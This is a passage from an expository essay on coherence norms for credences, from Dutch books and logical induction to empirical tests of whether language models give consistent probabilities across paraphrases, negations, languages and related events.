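A drift of 0.5 is the worst case, because it requires all the shifts to go the same way, as might happen if each wording sounded slightly more doubtful than the one before. If each shift were equally likely to go up or down, most would cancel out, and the typical drift over 100 rewordings would be about 0.05.

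A simple fix for paraphrases is to compare each wording with one reference wording instead of with its neighbor. If the model's probability for each wording must be within 0.005 of its probability for the reference, no two probabilities can differ by more than 0.01, however many wordings there are. This requires someone to see directly that each wording is equivalent to the reference, which is usually possible for questions about who directed a film but rarely for the first and last lines of a long proof.

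### Small sets of claims

Invariance covers only pairs of equivalent claims, and a model can be incoherent in other ways. Dragonevskiy proposes a series of norms based on the number of claims in a Dutch book. Level k requires that no trader can guarantee a profit by betting on at most k related claims. Level 2 covers a claim and its negation, or two wordings of one claim. Level 3 adds sets such as "A", "B" and "A and B".

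For a fixed k, the check is feasible because there aren't too many small sets. A list of 1,000 claims contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. Three claims can be true or false in at most eight combinations, so each triple takes little computation to test, and a computer can test them all.

The calculation is tiny only if you already know which of the eight combinations are possible. Dragonevskiy ensures this by building the test claims from templates. For two arbitrary sentences of arithmetic, finding the possible combinations might require a proof that nobody has. Local coherence limits how many claims a book can involve, but not how hard their connections are to see, so it still needs a rule about which connections count.

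It also permits incoherence that only shows up in larger sets. Suppose Ann, Bo and Cy all have different heights, and a model gives 0.9 to each of "Ann is taller than Bo", "Bo is taller than Cy" and "Cy is taller than Ann". The model passes at level 2 because any two of these claims can be true together. But at most two can be true, so a trader who sells the model one share in each collects $2.70 and pays out at most $2.

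The same thing can happen at much higher levels. Georgakopoulos and colleagues used map-coloring credences of 1/3 for each of three colors in every country. On a map of one country surrounded by a ring of 101 others, these credences are incoherent because three colors aren't enough. But a trader limited to 100 claims can't exploit them, because any 100 claims leave out at least one border, and three colors are enough for the map without that border.

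The main objection is that local coherence is too easy to satisfy without knowing anything. Dragonevskiy concedes that a consistent flat-earther loses no bets of this kind. A model that answers 0.5 to everything passes every paraphrase and negation test.

### Getting closer to coherence

A norm can also come in degrees. One measure of incoherence is how far the most affected credence has to move to reach the nearest coherent credences. The Fincher credences of 0.70 and 0.55 can both move to 0.625, so the distance is 0.075. Dragonevskiy gives a short proof of a known result that this distance equals the sure profit of a trader limited to one share in total. The graded norm is to keep the distance below some ε, or as small as one can.

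This is worth doing only if partial progress brings some of the benefit. Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel took up this question in 2017, and Dragonevskiy cites them for the graded benefits of approximate coherence. Suppose the model moves halfway to the nearest coherent point, from 0.70 and 0.55 to 0.6625 and 0.5875. The trader's sure profit falls by half. The squared error falls from 0.2925 to about 0.2841 if Fincher directed the film, and from 0.7925 to about 0.7841 if he didn't. Full coherence would have lowered the error by 0.01125 in each case, so going halfway achieves three quarters of that reduction. The squared error keeps falling along the straight line to the nearest coherent point, whatever is true and however many claims there are.

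Moving closer to coherence can also make credences less accurate, depending on the direction of the change. If the model instead keeps 0.70 and raises 0.55 to 0.60, its credences are closer together, but their total squared error rises to 0.85 if the claim is false. For a large set of claims, measuring the distance from coherence is also at least as hard as checking for coherence, because the distance is zero exactly when the credences are coherent.

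A graded norm does give a usable limit on how much confidence a chain of reasoning can lose. In a valid inference, coherent doubt about the conclusion is at most the sum of the doubts about the premises, where doubt is 1 minus credence. Dragonevskiy lets each step miss this limit by δ. If each of n steps also uses up to m extra premises, each with a doubt of at most ε, then

doubt about the conclusion ≤ doubt about the starting point + n(mε + δ)

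If the starting credence is 0.98, δ = 0.005, and each of ten steps adds one premise with credence 0.99, the credence in the conclusion must be at least 0.83. Dragonevskiy adds that a trader can exploit a model that is too confident in the conclusion. That is true only when the credence also has an upper limit, as in a chain of equivalences, because otherwise the conclusion might be true for reasons unrelated to the premises.

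### Coming together after a proof

The norms so far apply to credences at a single time, but others govern how credences must change. Dogramaci turns the amended version of Hacking's norms into rules of this kind. Under one such rule, once you can know that two claims you are considering are equivalent, you must revise your credences in them until they match.

Someone who has a credence of 0.9 that a theater has 1,147 seats and 0.4 that it has 31 times 37 seats has done nothing wrong if they haven't multiplied 31 by 37. Once they work out that the product is 1,147, they should have the same credence in both claims. The rule doesn't determine what that credence should be, which depends on their evidence. If an usher told them that there were 1,147 seats, 0.9 is presumably about right.

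Dogramaci's rules depend on what you can know, which doesn't have to be a truth of logic, so they also apply to someone who learns that Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens. A detective who knows that exactly one of the butler and the maid committed a murder must have credences in the two possibilities that sum to 1. In each case, the person must base the revision on the knowledge, so someone whose credences fit the rule by accident would not have followed it.

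One objection is that this norm doesn't apply until you are in a position to know the equivalence, however absurd your credences are. Dogramaci limits what you are in a position to know by assuming that you can know the result of a simple step, but not a remote theorem without a proof. Another of the rules is harder to accept, because it requires you to give a claim a credence of 1 whenever you are considering evidence that puts you in a position to know it. Andrew Wiles's first public proof of Fermat's last theorem contained an error, and no later evidence could lower a credence of 1, so mathematicians who check a long proof should probably keep some doubt.

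Skipper and Bjerring make "within reach" precise by letting n be the number of inference steps a reasoner can take. If B follows from A in at most n steps and your credence in A is x, you can reach a credence of at least x in B within n steps. For example, someone who is 70% confident that it's raining can become at least 70% confident that it's raining or snowing in one step. A reasoner with n = 10 can follow a chain of single-step equivalences from the first sentence to the eleventh but not to the hundredth, so being able to take each step doesn't make it logically omniscient.

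Franz Berto and Mark Jago object that this describes what people can infer, while a norm should say what they ought to infer. Skipper and Bjerring reply that the theory at least rules out excessive demands, if people ought to do only what they can. They also reply that inferring everything within reach would clutter the mind. This second reply is weak when someone has just asked about B, because B is then no longer clutter. The n-step limit would give a real requirement if combined with Dogramaci's condition that you are, or ought to be, considering the claim.

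The model itself also has a problem. It spreads probability over possible and impossible worlds, each with a list of the sentences true in it. Reasoning adds sentences to these lists without changing any world's probability, so it can raise a credence but never lower it. Someone with credences of 0.70 and 0.55 in two equivalent sentences could make them equal at 0.70 or higher, but not at 0.625. This can't be right in general, since working through an argument often makes people less confident.

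### Competence with the sentences in view

Elga and Rayo, who represent a mind by an access table with a separate credence function for each condition of choice, need a norm that rules out obvious incoherence without demanding omniscience. Theirs applies to people who understand "and", "or" and "not". In each condition, these words must work normally on the sentences the person is attending to. If those include A and B, then

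- cr(not-A) = 1 − cr(A)
- cr(A or B) = cr(A) + cr(B) − cr(A and B)
- cr(A and B) is no higher than cr(A) or cr(B)

Someone attending to "it is sunny" and "it is windy" may not be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. But someone who isn't attending to the parts of a contradiction may miss it. Elga and Rayo imagine Moriarty offering Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if a complicated sentence about the weather is true. The first half amounts to "it is sunny" and the second half to "it is windy but not sunny". The bet looks good to Watson if his credence in the whole sentence is above 5%. Instead of accepting, he works through the sentence part by part until his credence in it is 0 in every row of his table. The theory treats the decision to keep thinking like any other, so thinking is rational when its expected benefit exceeds that of the alternatives.

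This norm is too strict in some cases. In an example that Elga and Rayo credit to Dogramaci, a poker player waiting for a card has a credence of 4/52 that it will be an ace, 13/52 that it will be a heart, and 1/52 that it will be the ace of hearts. The norm then requires a credence of exactly 16/52 that it will be an ace or a heart, but an ordinary player could be slightly off without being irrational. Elga and Rayo accept this, and expect no neat formula to capture what is obvious to human beings.

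For a language model, the norm is more often too weak. It covers only "and", "or" and "not", so it doesn't apply to paraphrases like the Fincher questions, which fall under a separate and much vaguer requirement to understand one's words. It also puts no limit on differences between rows. If two conversations count as two conditions, a model can contradict in one what it said in the other without violating the norm.

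### Logical induction

Hacking's bookie, who is no cleverer than the bettor, has a precise descendant. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, describe a reasoner who sets prices for sentences in a formal language such as that of arithmetic. Each day a theorem prover adds to a list of proved sentences, and the reasoner publishes new prices. Traders buy and sell shares in the sentences at these prices, using strategies that a program can work out in a time polynomial in the number of the day. (*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), which presents the same theory, notes that this particular limit isn't crucial.)

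On a given day, a trader's holdings have a value under each way of making sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with what the theorem prover has proved so far. A trader exploits the reasoner if these values, taken over all days, have a lower limit but no upper limit, so that the trader risks a finite loss for a chance at unlimited gains. A reasoner meets the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficient trader exploits it.

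Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can meet this criterion for any theorem prover. The program combines the traders into one, adding more each day, and sets prices at which the combined trader has no reason to trade. It can find such prices because a trader's orders must change smoothly as prices change. Without that restriction, traders could buy the sentence "My price is below 50 cents" at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any other, so no price would stop the trading. With the restriction, there is always a price between those at which they buy and those at which they sell where they do neither.

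One of the traders compares a sentence φ with its double negation. If φ is cheaper by an amount d, the trader buys d shares of φ and sells d shares of "not not φ", for a sure profit of d². With prices of $0.55 and $0.70, the profit is $0.0225 a day. If the gap never closed, the total profit would grow without limit. A logical inductor's prices don't allow this, so the gap must shrink toward zero. If an equivalence is harder to prove, a trader can wait until the theorem prover proves it and then make the same trade.

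Over time, each sentence's price converges to a limit, and these limits satisfy all the probability axioms, so provably equivalent sentences have the same limiting price. This doesn't contradict the impossibility proofs, because no program outputs the limits. A program does output each day's prices, but on any day when "0 = 0" and "0 = 1" have different prices, some provably equivalent sentences do too.

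A logical inductor also learns patterns before it has proofs. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general. Running the program proves it for any single input, but that may take a very long time. For large enough n, a logical inductor assigns a high probability to "The output for input n is 0, 1 or 2" by day n, even if the run would take far longer. If the digits of π are hard to predict, it learns to assign about 10% to the claim that a particular distant digit is a 7.

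The criterion rules out both kinds of reasoner that pass many of the other norms. If a reasoner always gives 0.5 to "1 + 1 = 2", a trader can buy a share every day and make 50 cents on each one. If a reasoner is certain of a claim that is never proved, a trader can sell a share every day at $1. The trader can't lose, and gains a dollar a day if the claim is false. The dogmatist was safe from the earlier argument from sure loss because no profit was guaranteed, but an unlimited possible gain at limited risk is enough to violate this criterion.

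The main objection is that these results guarantee nothing about any particular day. When Garrabrant and colleagues say that an inductor learns a pattern in a "timely manner", they mean that its prices are accurate from some day onward, with no limit on how late that day is. They also prove that changing a reasoner's prices on finitely many days doesn't affect whether it is a logical inductor. A reasoner could keep the gap between $0.55 and $0.70 for a million days, lose $22,500 to the double-negation trader and still meet the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The theory shows that a bounded reasoner can approach coherence while keeping an open mind, but we can't use it to judge whether a language model that gives two answers today is at fault.

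### Estimates from arguments

A logical inductor relies on whichever methods have done well so far. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) instead considers a heuristic estimator, a hypothetical program that takes a mathematical expression and a set of arguments about it, and outputs a best guess at the expression's value based only on those arguments.

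Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no information about any digit, the natural guess for each is 4.5, so the estimated sum is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5. A proof that the second is 4 lowers it back to 90, and after all twenty proofs the estimate equals the true sum, 78.

Christiano and colleagues want an estimator to meet several conditions. It should estimate a plain number correctly. Its estimate for a sum should be the sum of its estimates for the parts. If an argument proves that a quantity is at least 0, its estimate should be at least 0. The estimate for 2 must be 2, but without an argument, the estimate for 2 × 2 doesn't have to be 4.

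These conditions imply a version of the invariance norm. Suppose the estimator receives proofs that X − Y and Y − X are both at least 0. Its estimate for X − Y must then be 0, so its estimates for X and Y must be equal. If X and Y each equal 1 when a particular claim is true and 0 when it is false, the estimates act as credences in those claims. Equivalent claims can then have different credences until the estimator receives a proof that they are equivalent, after which their credences must be the same.

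The new condition in the paper is that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. Write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π, and let Π′ be some of those arguments. Then iterated estimation requires that

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

Before the estimator sees any proofs about the digits, its estimate is 90, so it should expect its estimate after the first proof to be 90 too. By the same condition, a reasoner that can foresee its credence drifting from 0.75 to 0.25 as it thinks through 100 rewordings should already have lowered that credence. Shifts that it can't predict don't violate the condition.

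A related condition, error orthogonality, is that the estimator shouldn't expect the error in its estimate based on all the arguments in Π to be correlated with any estimate based on only some of them. If it did, it could improve the full estimate by adding a multiple of the partial one.

A program might satisfy iterated estimation without being any better at estimating, by recognizing questions about its own future estimates and repeating its current one. Christiano and colleagues therefore tried an alternative that requires errors to average out over a known range of problems. In one case study, computing even a linear estimator of this kind was as hard as the hardest counting problems. In another, the accurate estimator sometimes gave negative answers for a quantity that had to be positive. They conclude that this approach is unlikely to succeed, and nobody has yet built an estimator that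 meets all the conditions they want. For now, these conditions are constraints on a future theory, whereas one can already apply the norms that are local and require little computation to a model's answers.

### The norms compared

In the table, the dogmatist is certain of every truth value in one row of a truth table, and the uninformative reasoner assigns credence 0.5 to every claim. None of the norms covers payoff equivalence.

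| Norm | Grades of equivalence covered | Cost of checking | Does the dogmatist pass? | Does the uninformative reasoner pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same credence for the same standard form | Format, many paraphrases, some simple logic | One quick comparison per pair | Yes | Yes |
| Tolerance for each rewording | Any recognized step, but differences add up | One comparison per step | Yes | Yes |
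| Local coherence (Dragonevskiy) | Any, if the connection is known | Polynomial for fixed k | Yes | Yes for paraphrases and negations; not for some larger sets |
| Graded coherence | Any, up to ε | At least as hard as full coherence for large sets | Yes | Yes for paraphrases and negations; not if ε is small and the set includes a logical truth |
| Revision after learning (Dogramaci) | Any, including names, once the reasoner can know the equivalence | Requires judging what the reasoner has considered and can know | Yes for equivalences; not if it can know that it is wrong | Yes for equivalences; not after seeing a proof |
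| n-step reasoning (Skipper and Bjerring) | Simple logic, and longer proofs as n grows | Quick for small n, but rises steeply | Yes | Not if it stays at 0.5 on a truth it can prove in n steps |
| Competence with sentences in view (Elga and Rayo) | Simple logic, within one condition | Quick, given what the reasoner is attending to | Yes | Not if it is attending to both A and not-A |
| Logical induction (Garrabrant and colleagues) | Simple logic and remote mathematics, in the limit | No finite record of prices can settle it | Not if it stays certain of a claim that is never proved | No |
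| Heuristic estimation (Christiano and colleagues) | Logic and mathematics, once an argument proves the equivalence | No known estimator to check | Only until an argument proves it wrong | Only until an argument settles a claim |

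## How consistent current models are

A gap between two answers, such as 0.70 and 0.55, can have at least three causes. Chatbots pick their words partly at random, so a model might give both answers when asked the same question twice. If each wording gets a steady answer and the two answers still differ, the model is sensitive to wording. And if the questions differ by a logical step, such as a negation, the model may have got that step wrong. Averaging over many answers removes only the gap that comes from chance, so a good test also measures how much the answers vary when the question stays the same.

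Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, give an example in which random variation makes a model's individual answers incoherent even though its average answers are coherent. Suppose a token is either red or blue, and a model answers 0.2 or 0.8 at random both to "The token is red" and to "The token is blue". The average answer to each is 0.5, so the averages sum to 1, as they should. But a single pair of answers sums to 0.4 a quarter of the time and to 1.6 another quarter, and the sum differs from 1 by 0.3 on average.

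In several recent tests, models' answers to the same question varied little by chance. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the same questions about share prices five times, it gave the same answer every time to 95% of them. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked Jev, a TypeSafe model that returns a probability instead of text, every question twice. The two answers differed by 0.012 on average.

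### Formats, paraphrases and stray remarks

Li and colleagues gave Jev and an open language model, Qwen3.8-27B, 160 items that each fall under exactly one of three labels. In most of them, a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open ("neutral"). They asked about each label separately ("Is it true that the label is neutral?") and also asked which of the three applied. The probability of the same label differed between these formats by an average of 0.091 for Jev and 0.131 for Qwen, measured by its token probabilities. Every prompt stated that exactly one of the three labels applied, so the difference is hard to justify, even though TypeSafe warns that a yes-or-no question is absolute while a choice is relative to the options offered.

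Results for paraphrases depend heavily on how researchers measure credence. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* tested Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking on 1,500 facts, each worded two ways. It sampled 16 answers per wording and took the share of answers that agreed as the credence. That share differed between wordings by 0.163 on average. Some of this must be noise. If a model gives its most common answer half the time, two batches of 16 answers to the same wording will differ by 0.14 on average, though the noise is smaller for answers it gives nearly always. When the model stated its confidence instead, the difference was only 0.025, but nearly all the stated numbers were extreme, and a model that states near-certainty about everything will pass any paraphrase test.

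A simple rewording rarely changes a yes-or-no answer. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, rewrote questions in the passive voice and found that models got both versions right between 94% and 99.7% of the time. These results don't show that credences are equally stable, because a model's credence could fall from 0.95 to 0.60 without changing its answer from "yes".

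Irrelevant sentences placed before a question can also change a model's answer. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, put remarks such as "Many tourists visited the ancient castle during the weekend" before an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace. Answers that shifted less were more likely to be correct. They also tested 26 models on a set of high-school statistics questions, and the newer models' answers shifted less. That could mean that models are becoming less sensitive to context, or just that the newer ones know more statistics.

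### Translations

Models are still only partly consistent across languages. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) tested 30 models on the same questions in six languages. Larger models were more accurate overall, but several with over 20 billion parameters were still noticeably more accurate in some languages than in others. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) sampled 20 answers per fact and language from four open models, including Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-20b, translated the answers into English and compared their frequencies across languages. It found the models "systematically unstable" across languages. However, 20 answers give only a rough estimate of a distribution, so two samples in the same language would also have differed somewhat.

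Consistency is hard to separate from accuracy. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) points out that a perfectly accurate model is also perfectly consistent. Suppose a model makes independent errors in two languages and its wrong answers never match. If its accuracy rises from 60% to 90% in both, its agreement with itself rises from 36% to 81%, even though its errors are still independent. The paper therefore compares methods separately for pairs of answers that are both right, both wrong, or one of each. Most of the information must come from the pairs that are both wrong, because two right answers agree anyway and a right answer rarely agrees with a wrong one.

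*Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) instead counts how many of the claims that a model judges correctly in English it also judges correctly in another language. Making the same mistake in both languages doesn't raise the score. That is sensible for a fact-checker, but it doesn't test the invariance norm, which a model could meet by believing the same falsehood in every language. It measures how well knowledge carries over from English. Von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) study the same problem with *PolyFact*, a set of 60,000 facts in 12 languages. They tried several training remedies, and none was best on every measure.

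### Reversed facts

In 2023 Berglund and colleagues described the "reversal curse". *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) repeats their example, in which GPT-4 correctly named Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer but said it didn't have the information when asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was. A fair test has to reverse the relation as well as the names. "Roses are flowers" does not imply "Flowers are roses", and *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns against treating every such swap as a valid inverse.

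The reversal curse persists in its original form when a model is trained on a fact in only one direction. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model on sentences like "Alice's husband is Bob", and it almost never produced the reverse, "Bob's wife is Alice". Changing the training data raised its success rate on the reversed facts to 50%.

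Much larger models also have this problem. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones, but this difference disappeared when they could choose from a list of answers. Reasoning before answering helped most with hard cases such as the reverse questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could also reproduce 95% to 98% of the facts when given the passage leading up to them, so the information was nearly always in the model. This is very close to Elga and Rayo's phone book, which has the right entries in an order that doesn't help someone who starts from the number. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found signs that some training methods fix the problem by storing each direction as a separate entry, like printing a second phone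 book ordered by number.

Strictly speaking, a model with the reversal curse doesn't violate the invariance norm, because the questions about Cruise's mother and Pfeiffer's son have different answers. The norm does apply to "Is Pfeiffer Cruise's mother?" and "Is Cruise Pfeiffer's son?", and the results with lists of answers suggest that large models would do about equally well on both.

### Negation and simple logic

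In 2024 Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths reported that language models' probability judgments were incoherent in ways that resembled human errors. GPT-5, a stronger model, is far more coherent than people, at least within one conversation. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) asked it for 78 probabilities about the 2020 US presidential election, in 553 sessions that each matched a participant in an earlier human study. For a given state, the sum of its probabilities for a Trump win and a Biden win differed from 1 by 0.00004 on average, compared with 0.248 for the human participants. It gave "A and B" a higher probability than A or B alone in 18.8% of cases, compared with 58.5% for people.

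The near-perfect sums are weaker evidence of consistency than they seem. GPT-5 could always see its seven most recent answers, and the six questions about single states came first. So when it gave a probability for the second of two candidates, it could still see its answer for the first.

Imel and Qi asked their questions in separate calls, and the results were much worse. Their prompts came from a simulation in which each agent sees its neighbors' probabilities for a claim and then revises its own. They made a second version of each prompt that replaced the claim with its opposite and every probability p with 1 − p, so the answers to the two versions should have summed to 1. For Qwen3-4B they summed to 1.18 on average. In a controlled set of 24 cases, the gap between the sum and 1 was two to ten times as large as the change in either answer when the prompt was paraphrased, so ordinary sensitivity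 to wording is too small to explain it. The gap also remained after averaging 80 answers per question, which rules out chance. But the three models they tested had only 3 to 4 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to larger ones.

Li and colleagues asked Qwen, a mid-sized model, 480 pairs of questions: whether a label was correct, and whether it was not. They measured its credence both from its token probabilities and from the number it stated.

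| Reading | Average distance from a sum of 1 | Average sum | "Yes" to both | "No" to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 1.05 | 31 | 1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, token probabilities | 0.293 | 0.74 | 4 | 196 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, stated probabilities | 0.122 | 1.05 | 47 | 10 |

Qwen's token probabilities and stated probabilities err in opposite directions, so at least part of the incoherence comes from how its beliefs are measured. From the token probabilities alone, Qwen would appear to reject both a statement and its negation, but its stated probabilities lean slightly toward accepting both. Probes of activations give different numbers again, and *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) found its probe results close to coherent in 12 models. The word "not" doesn't explain the low sums, because the token probabilities missed by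 even more, 0.343, when the question was whether the label was "either" of the other two. Li and colleagues had switched off Qwen's reasoning, and leaving it on might have helped.

Reasoning greatly improved GPT-5.4's results on some kinds of question and greatly worsened them on others. Gu and Chen wrote 350 families of questions, each with a base question such as "Is it true that cats are mammals?" and four reformulations, such as "Is it NOT the case that it is NOT true that cats are mammals?" Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 got 98.9% of the base questions right, but it got all five versions right in only 86.6% of families, and in 50% of those about nested negation. At a high reasoning setting, the figure for nested negation rose to 94%. But on questions about "all" and "some" it fell from 92% to 20%, because GPT-5.4 wrongly answered "Cannot be determined" 119 times out of 250. An older reasoning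 model, o4-mini, got all five versions right in 96.9% of families.

A family counts as consistent only if every answer in it is correct, which is a strict standard. If a model gets 3% of questions wrong and its errors are independent, about one family in seven will contain a mistake. The English wording may also cause some errors, since "Is it not the case that ...?" can be a rhetorical question that expects a "yes". But the jump from 50% to 94% suggests that GPT-5.4 was mostly losing track of the negations. OpenAI has since released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and we can't tell from Gu and Chen's results whether either model would still lose track of them.

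None of these studies tests claims that differ only in which name they use for the same person, such as Mark Twain and Samuel Clemens, or claims whose mathematical equivalence is hard to see. There is therefore the least evidence about the grades of equivalence where a difference in credence is easiest to excuse.

### Arbitrage profit

Testing one kind of pair at a time misses any incoherence that appears only when many credences come together. Andrews and Sarkar measure all of it at once, as the largest profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's probabilities:

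profit(p) = max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], where Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here pᵢ is the model's probability for event i, and bᵢ is the number of shares in that event that the trader buys, or sells if bᵢ is negative. Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. The minimum is the trader's profit in the worst outcome for a given set of bets, and the maximum is the largest such profit over all allowed sets of bets. The cap of one share in total keeps the profit finite.

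This profit equals the distance from coherence in the graded norm, which is the largest change that any single probability needs. The trader's worst-case profit is the same over probability distributions as over single outcomes, because the worst distribution can put all its weight on the worst outcome. By the minimax theorem, it is also the same if the distribution is fixed first and the trader bets knowing it. The trader then does best by staking everything on the event whose probability under the distribution differs most from the model's. The worst distribution for the trader is the one that makes this largest difference as small as possible, which is the nearest coherent set of credences.

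One model gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two adjacent ranges and 0.8167 to the two combined. The trader buys a third of a share in each range and sells a third of a share in the combination, for a profit of (0.8167 − 0.4000 − 0.3833) / 3, or about 0.011, whatever the return is. Raising the two separate probabilities and lowering the combined one by this amount makes them consistent.

Andrews and Sarkar showed each model 60 days of a stock's returns and asked about the next day's return, measured in standard deviations. The return could be below −1, between −1 and 0, between 0 and 1, or above 1. These four ranges combine into 14 events, excluding the impossible one and the certain one. Andrews and Sarkar asked about each event in a separate session, for 100 stock-date pairs.

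GPT-OSS-120B had an average profit of 0.002, so moving its probabilities by about 0.2 percentage points would typically have made them coherent. Rounding could account for at most 0.00005 of this. At the other extreme, Mistral Small 3.2 had an average profit of 0.199. The 15 models included Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, yet GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was the most coherent of all. On this test, at least, newer models are not reliably more coherent. (Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2.)

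Accuracy varied much less than coherence, with average Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. But stock returns are hard to predict, which leaves little room for one model to beat another. If the returns followed a standard bell curve, someone who knew only that would expect a score of about 0.205. The contrast between coherence and accuracy might be much smaller in a field where knowledge helps more. Even with stock returns, the more coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two rankings.

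The remaining experiments used only GPT-OSS-120B. Adding a remark to the prompt could raise the profit about tenfold. The most harmful remarks were "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" and one in which the user admitted knowing little about forecasting but reported a gut feeling of around 70%. Mentioning a morning coffee was also harmful.

Some of this inconsistency may be excusable. A model that gives a little weight to the user's gut feeling will raise its probability for an event in one session and for the opposite event in another, and each answer might be defensible by itself. But optimism about a stock is the same evidence in all 14 sessions, so it should shift the probabilities together, and the coffee shouldn't shift them at all.

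Logical connections between events increased the profit. Adding events can never lower the profit, because a trader can ignore the new ones, so Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets of the same size. In some sets, four of the events were all the ways that another event in the set could happen, so their probabilities had to add up to its probability. The other sets had no such link. The profit was higher for the linked sets by 0.001 for events about two stocks and by 0.002 for events on two days, which are large differences compared with the original average of 0.002.

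When the researchers asked about all 14 events in one prompt, the profit fell almost to zero. GPT-OSS-120B can therefore produce coherent probabilities when related questions appear in the same prompt. This doesn't show that it had coherent credences beforehand, since it could have adjusted the numbers to fit each other as it wrote them.

### Sixteen prompts and one belief

Payoff equivalence concerns choices, so it needs a different kind of test. Smolin and Wilder used 16 prompts. In three they asked how likely something was, and in 13 they asked for a decision. One decision prompt is plain, and the other 12 express each of four thresholds in all three payoff-equivalent forms (a minimum probability, a cost ratio and a bet). Nine models each judged 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf,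 and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

Their statistical model assumes that one hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lies behind all the answers about a case. A stated probability equals z on average. For decisions,

logit(probability of acting) = α + β × logit(z)

where logit(z) = ln(z / (1 − z)), β is positive, and each prompt has its own α and β. The model is as likely to act as not when logit(z) = −α/β. If α = 1.4 and β = 2, that happens at z ≈ 0.33, which is right for an instruction to act above one third. If α = 0, it happens at 0.5.

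Smolin and Wilder estimated a hidden number, z, from the three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding a second hidden number barely improved the predictions. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Terra, showed little of the weaker models' reluctance to bet.

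A good fit does not establish consistency, because each prompt has its own α and β. A model could act above 0.33 in one framing and only above 0.5 in another and still fit perfectly. Smolin and Wilder therefore compare the thresholds directly and show that, for the best models, two framings are enough to predict the third. But they described each case in only one way, so a model whose answers changed whenever someone reworded the patient's record would also have passed.

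### The model or the conversation

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning differs from one attempt to the next. Smolin and Wilder had two models of different capability, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five separate pieces of reasoning about a case and then give five probabilities after each. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from which piece of reasoning the model had written. (Half is a proportion, not a size. If all the probabilities had been between 0.58 and 0.62, half of the variation would still be tiny.)

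This raises the question of whether the believer is the model (the trained network that every user shares) or a single conversation (the network together with the text so far). If it is the conversation, a credence of 0.70 in one conversation and 0.55 in another is no more incoherent than a disagreement between two people. Smolin and Wilder don't claim to settle this. They found that answers given after one piece of reasoning usually predicted other answers given after the same reasoning better than they predicted answers given after different reasoning, though they helped to predict those too. So separate conversations with these models share many beliefs, but not all.

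In some other results, models were more coherent when they answered related questions in the same conversation. GPT-OSS-120B was nearly coherent when it saw all 14 questions together, and GPT-5 was nearly perfect on complements when it could see its earlier answers. But Jev was no more coherent when asked ten related questions in one request than when asked them separately.

Differences between conversations can't fully explain GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence. Its credences for different questions didn't fit together, even though its answers to a given question hardly ever changed from one conversation to the next. So the conversations weren't different believers who had each reached their own view. Treating each question as the start of a different kind of conversation, with its own believer, would excuse every possible inconsistency between wordings, just as an access table with a separate row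 for every wording would. For DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemma 3 12B, whose credences depend on how they happened to reason, it makes more sense to apply coherence norms to one conversation at a time. A user who asks a question once and acts on the answer is exposed to variation both between wordings and between conversations.

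## What a belief probe measures

Two measurements of the same model can disagree even when the wording is the same, as Qwen's token probabilities and stated probabilities did. A belief probe computes a number from the model's activations instead of using its answer. That number may be closer to what the model believes, but only if the probe responds to belief and not to something that usually accompanies it.

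### How a linear probe works

The simplest probes look for a direction in the activations along which true statements differ from false ones. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, built probes for the Llama 2 models in four steps:

1. Collect simple statements of known truth value, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam."
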